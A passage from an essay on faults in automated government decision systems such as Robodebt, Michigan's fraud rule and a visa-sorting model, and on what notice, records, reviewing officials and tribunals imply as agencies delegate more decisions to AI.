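Much the same team also studied explanations in *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications. The model can find an applicant eligible, but officers make every refusal and don't see the model's rules. The department's published impact assessment rates the effect on applicants as moderate, and government scientists who reviewed the model praised it as transparent. The paper compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, about 5% of which fell into groups specific to visitor visas.

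In one post, a traveller who needed a visa for a four-hour layover was refused for insufficient funds after declaring C$1,500. The letter didn't include the amount that would have been enough. Posters tried to work out such thresholds by comparing their results, which works best for people with common circumstances.

These posts can't show that the model treated anyone wrongly, because officers made the refusals and people who post about a refusal are not a typical sample. The posts are better evidence about the letters. An auditor may want to know that the model is a decision tree that the department retrains every three months, but the traveller needs to know which fact led to the refusal. Neither study measured whether disclosure led to more successful challenges. The department could test this by adding the officer's specific reason to a random half of its refusal letters and comparing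 how many people in each half later got the decision reversed.

American states have a similar gap between disclosure and rights. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. Someone who gets no notice therefore can't use the framework to demand one.

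### The errors nobody found

All of this evidence comes from faults that somebody exposed. Twelve known failures would mean 15 faulty systems in total if outsiders expose 80% of faulty systems, and 120 if they expose 10%. The cases don't show which figure is closer. They also don't show how many systems work well, because people seldom sue over a correct decision.

The same problem affects the patterns. Lawyers appear to find most faults partly because a fault that no lawyer took up is less likely to be known. Errors in people's favour, like Colorado's overpayments to students, are also less likely to come to light, and so are small losses. An error that costs 100,000 people $5 a month takes $6 million a year from them, but hardly anyone would go to court over $60.

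The times in the table are probably too short as well, because they leave out errors that have not yet been found. Suppose ten faulty systems start in the same year, and outsiders expose four of them, after one, two, three and four years. Those four took 2.5 years on average. If the other six are still undetected after five years, the average for all ten is at least four years.

Estimating the real rate would take a random sample of systems, including ones nobody has complained about. The 445 federal uses that agencies call "high-impact" would be a good place to start. Auditors could pick 60 at random and have staff redo 100 decisions from each without seeing the software's answer. At $100 a decision, the cost I assumed for Michigan, this would cost $600,000. If none of the 60 had a serious fault, probably no more than about 5% of the 445 would. Auditors would need another test for uses that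 don't produce decisions staff can redo. They should also have staff redo a sample of decisions that officials made without software, because officials' mistakes go uncounted too.

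## What the cases predict about deeper delegation to AI

The faults in these cases usually lasted until four conditions were met: people had notice of the decision, a record showed how the agency had reached it, an official had the power to reverse it, and an independent forum could step in if the official refused. Correction tended to take a long time when one was missing, as in Colorado, where the software kept no usable record, and in Robodebt, where the tribunal's rulings bound only the parties.

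The prediction for AI is conditional. If models make more of the decisions and agencies keep fewer officials, a fault will last longer wherever the change weakens one of these conditions and nothing replaces it. Decisions could still improve overall, because the models may make fewer mistakes. Roughly,

harm = N × p × L × T

where N is the number of decisions a month, p is the share that a fault makes wrong, L is the loss from each wrong decision, and T is the number of months before the agency corrects the fault. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a month and a wrong decision costs $500. If officials misread a rule in 5% of claims and the office corrects this after a year, claimants lose $3 million. A model that gets only 1% of claims wrong does the same damage if nobody corrects it for five years. Accuracy tests measure p, but the four conditions mostly determine T, which in the earlier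 cases ran from under a year to about six years.

### Notice and the record

Notice should be the easiest condition to keep. Tennessee put off correcting its vague letters, but a language model can write a specific one for each person at almost no cost. Nicholas Caputo, a law and policy scholar, suggests in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that models could explain to each welfare applicant why the agency refused the claim. But a model may write a persuasive letter that doesn't give the true reason. An agency can reduce this risk by first recording the facts and the rule that decided the case, then using the model only to put them into words.

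AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, complicate this. An agent that handles an unemployment claim might ask an employer for wage records, choose between two workers with the same name, close the request after ten days without a reply, and then refuse the claim. The applicant hears only about the refusal. In Michigan, much of the damage came from such an intermediate step, the rule that treated silence as fraud.

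An agent's record therefore has to cover every step, and here AI could improve on officials. When investigators asked who had removed the 2014 legal advice from a reply to Australia's Ombudsman, nobody involved could remember. In the humanities grants case, saved prompts and answers let the court see exactly what DOGE had asked about each project. An agency can also run a model again with one fact changed, which it can't do with an official's past judgment.

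A log still shows only the model's inputs and outputs, and a rerun needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Caputo would require the record that courts review to include a "Model and System Dossier" documenting each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. He would also require new procedure when an update amounts to changing the rule that the model applies. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that agencies that use a language model in rulemaking must already explain how they chose and prompted it and why they consider the results reliable. But a person who has lost a benefit also needs the log of their own case, and an agency could have a complete dossier without keeping that log.

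### An official with the power to reverse a decision

This condition is the most at risk, and officials began losing that power long before modern AI. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced the change at two Dutch agencies in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*.

Until the mid-1960s, the officials who awarded student grants knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. Then the ministry brought in computers and had to standardise one step after another, because a step can be automated only if the earlier ones produce fixed categories. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student formally objected.

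Traffic fines changed in a similar way in 1990. Before then, a driver who could prove that a road sign was missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. Under the new system, cameras recorded speeding, a central agency sent out the fines, and the law no longer allowed that reduction.

Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved to the software's designers, who decided how to define vague terms. The student grant system, for instance, applied the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court rejected. Citron later found something similar in Colorado. But Bovens and Zouridis did not want the old system back. Its officials had given some girls smaller grants because they could sew their own clothes, and one department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

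Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, whom Bovens and Zouridis cite in a footnote, found in 2000 that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported officials fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily. On that evidence, an official who spends the day approving a computer's proposals may make worse decisions than either a careful official or a good program. An agency with money for only a few officials would do better to have them hear objections, with full authority to change the result. Bovens and Zouridis similarly suggested guaranteeing that staff would assess a person's individual situation on request, along with hardship clauses and public access to the decision rules.

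Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that apply detailed law to thousands of routine cases. A statute made up of if-then rules is easy to program, but one that tells officials to weigh competing interests is not. Language models weaken this limit, because they will produce an answer even to a question such as whether repaying a debt would cause undue hardship. The shift they described can therefore extend to decisions that used to need an official.

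### An independent forum

Courts and tribunals will remain, but most of them correct one case at a time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which discusses Australian government departments, warns that AI agents act too quickly and in too great a volume for any accountable official to review each act. It also questions whether the constitution permits a government to delegate its core functions without meaningful oversight. The tribunal that heard Robodebt cases could not keep up even with a program that only averaged people's income. A court or tribunal will do better if its rulings apply to every case that a faulty system has decided, as the Dutch Council of State's 2019 ruling on repayments did.

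The legal tests may also need revising. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) points out that scholars who study how courts review agencies' reasoning have assumed that the decision makers are human.

### Whether the state still needs people

The safeguards Bovens and Zouridis proposed depend on governments being willing to adopt them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that elections are only part of what makes governments willing. States have also needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the administration, and citizens could refuse. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can act more independently of them. If AI systems generated most of the taxable income and did most of the administrative work, any state could drift in that direction without anyone planning it, even while still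 holding elections.

Robodebt offers some support for this. The department had enough officers to review only about a tenth of the cases the government planned to pursue. This shortage limited how many weak claims the government could make against citizens, whatever ministers wanted, until automation removed the need for an officer to look at each case.

Other evidence weakens the argument. Officials who objected, such as Michigan's policy lawyer, mostly failed to stop anything, so the need for their cooperation restrained the state less than the theory suggests. Many of the people who lost money or care were poor, disabled or out of work, and the state depended very little on their taxes or labour. Courts often ruled for them anyway, so legal rights must have some force without economic leverage.

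Kulveit and colleagues could answer that lawyers, judges and voters enforced those rights, and that AI could take over much of their work too. The earlier cases cannot settle this, because they all arose in states that still needed most of their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes a related argument, that a bureaucracy can fulfil its purposes only if its officials are moral agents, whom others can hold responsible. But it also describes the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order as if he agreed with it. Administrative law has limited officials' discretion for a century, so an obedient program partly achieves what the law was meant to do. Replacing officials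 with such programs would mean losing the occasional official who refuses an order or warns an outsider.

### Fewer officials and one shared model

The US government has been cutting staff while it adopts AI. Caputo cites a February 2025 order that told agencies to prepare large-scale staff reductions, and a 2026 rule that lets the government dismiss people in some career posts without the usual procedures or appeals. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been losing claims examiners while it extends its automated tool to more disability claims. In several of the earlier cases, insiders were the first to see the fault. Fewer insiders with less protection will presumably report fewer faults, though this will be hard to measure because there is no record of the faults they don't report.

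Expertise may take longer to disappear, but it's harder to replace. Allegheny's hotline workers could spot faulty scores, probably in part because they had learned the job without scores. An agency that no longer decides cases by hand also stops training people who can tell when the software is wrong.

Agencies may also end up using the same model. Suppose ten states each have their own software, and each has an independent 10% chance of misreading a rule about irregular incomes. On average one state gets it wrong, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they share a model with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still one state, but the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. The shared mistake would also be harder to notice, because no state would stand out by refusing far more students than its neighbours.

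Sharing a model can speed up repairs, because one successful appeal could expose the fault in all ten states. But someone has to tell the other states, and the vendor may see no need to, as the Deloitte executive's comment about its Medicaid systems suggests.

The vendor also gains influence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an argument that the law governing people who act for others overlooks "shadow principals", who have a lasting but hidden influence over AI agents. A company that can retrain a model used by ten states would be an example.

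### What AI could improve

Caputo starts from a problem that predates AI. Government needs expertise to handle complicated matters, but as it becomes more expert, outsiders find it harder to follow what it does. Courts therefore check whether an agency followed the required steps instead of whether its conclusion was right. Changing a single number in the US air quality standard for fine particles, for example, took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. If AI made such records easy to search and question, courts and the public could again examine whether the agency's conclusion was right.

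He expects the most from AI in decisions that apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of people, including most benefit claims. Where officials have to choose between values, he thinks AI should only set out the choices. His argument is about what is possible, and he concedes that agencies and courts may not carry it out well.

Coglianese welcomes the shift of discretion from officials to system designers that worried Bovens and Zouridis. Thousands of officials can each drift from what the legislature wanted, whereas a program applies the goal its designers set, and there are far fewer designers to supervise. The disagreement depends on whether anyone outside can see the designers' choices and overrule them. Robodebt supports both views. A few managers kept an unlawful method going for years, but because so few people had made the decisions, investigators could name two of them. By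 contrast, nobody is answerable in the same way for the differences between disability judges' decisions.

Models could also check far more decisions than staff can. Michigan already uses an AI tool this way for food assistance, though the state's figures do not show how often its flags are right. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. A second model rereads them all and flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, for 875 flags in total. At half an hour each, staff could check the flagged decisions in about 440 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to check all 10,000, and they would cut the errors from 500 to 100.

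This works much less well if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If it flagged only 20% of the wrong decisions, staff would find 100 errors and miss 400, and they might take the short list as a sign that few decisions were wrong. To check, they could redo 400 of the unflagged claims by hand, which would take another 200 hours. They would expect to find about four errors if the checker works well and about 17 if it doesn't. So an agency can save most of the labour, but it still needs people who can decide a claim without the software.

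Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. This would give agencies a reason to do such work. The standards would have to cover the right things, which the veterans' department's checklist for automated grants did not.

AI can also help claimants. According to the same Regulatory Review article, Samuel Becher and Benjamin Alarie argue that agents could widen access to legal knowledge and flag legal risks before harm occurs. Kulveit and colleagues, who are more pessimistic, also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. Such help could matter because most people never appeal. An assistant could have told a Michigan worker that the 30-day deadline had an exception for good cause, which the state's notices left out.

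More appeals also need more reviewers. If AI made appealing so easy that Australia's aged care department received ten times as many review requests, it would need nearly ten years at its recent pace to deal with seven months of requests. The department would be tempted to let a model decide them, but an appeal would add very little if the same model had made the original decision. A better use of AI would be to group similar appeals. If software found 400 people raising the same objection, one of their appeals could go to a tribunal for a binding ruling. Robodebt's unpublished decisions prevented such a ruling.

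### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the software in the earlier cases was simple, and people chose what it did. Robodebt's managers already knew of the legal objection, so a more intelligent system would not have helped them. The Dutch repayment demands came from a rule that officials and judges applied. These cases are good evidence of how governments respond to complaints, but weak evidence of how often a capable model makes mistakes.

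The cases are also weak evidence about how AI autonomy affects due process. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the Houston teachers' case to support its argument that the fluid way AI agents operate erodes procedural due process. But the Houston software was a statistical calculation, not an agent, and it was hard to challenge because it was secret. If an agency logged and disclosed an AI agent's steps, the agent's decisions could be easier to challenge than the Houston calculation.

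Language models improve on the older systems in some ways, but their errors can be harder to find and fix. Someone can find a rules engine's mistake by comparing its refusals, and a programmer can then fix the rule. A language model may misread one file and handle a similar one correctly, so each error looks isolated and there is no single rule to fix.

However, AI can remove lack of staff as an excuse for some shortcuts. The department that ran Robodebt did not have the staff to request pay records from employers in every case, but an agent could send the requests and read the replies. It could also reopen every affected case once someone had found a fault, whereas Michigan took about two years to finish reviewing its automated findings after it stopped making them. Officials who wanted the savings might still have taken the shortcut.

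Only one case here, the cancellation of the humanities grants, involved a language model helping to take something from people, and two officials with a careless prompt caused most of that damage. Two current uses are more modest. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to categorise public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. Neither use takes a benefit away from anyone, though counting opponents cannot replace answering their objections.

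### What would count as evidence

An introduction to a symposium on Notice & Comment leaves open whether AI will add to agencies' capacity or weaken it. Agencies could collect most of the figures that would help decide:

| Measure | Result that would favour the pessimists | Result that would favour the optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample of decisions that staff redo by hand | Same or higher after staff cuts | Lower, including for unusual cases |
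| Time from the first internal warning to a correction for everyone | Longer | Shorter |
| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | Few | Most |
| Appeals | Growing backlog, or the same model decides them | Repeated successes lead the agency to change the rule |
| Faults in a model that several agencies share | Each agency finds the fault separately | All of them fix it soon after the first report |

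Reviewers have sent back a rising share of veterans' disability decisions, as a pessimist would expect, but this evidence is ambiguous because the law changed in the same years.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking political indicators such as how complex legislation is, how large a role AI plays in the legal process, and how much democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Complexity is a poor indicator because US administrative law was growing more complex long before AI. A better test would be whether governments that come to rely less on taxing people's work also become slower to correct mistakes that hurt people with little economic power.

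Above all, an agency should test an algorithm before giving up its human process. Coglianese recommends that officials first decide a random set of cases in parallel with the algorithm and that experts examine the disagreements. The agency would have to repeat this whenever the model changes significantly, so it needs to retain some of those officials and keep giving them real cases to decide.
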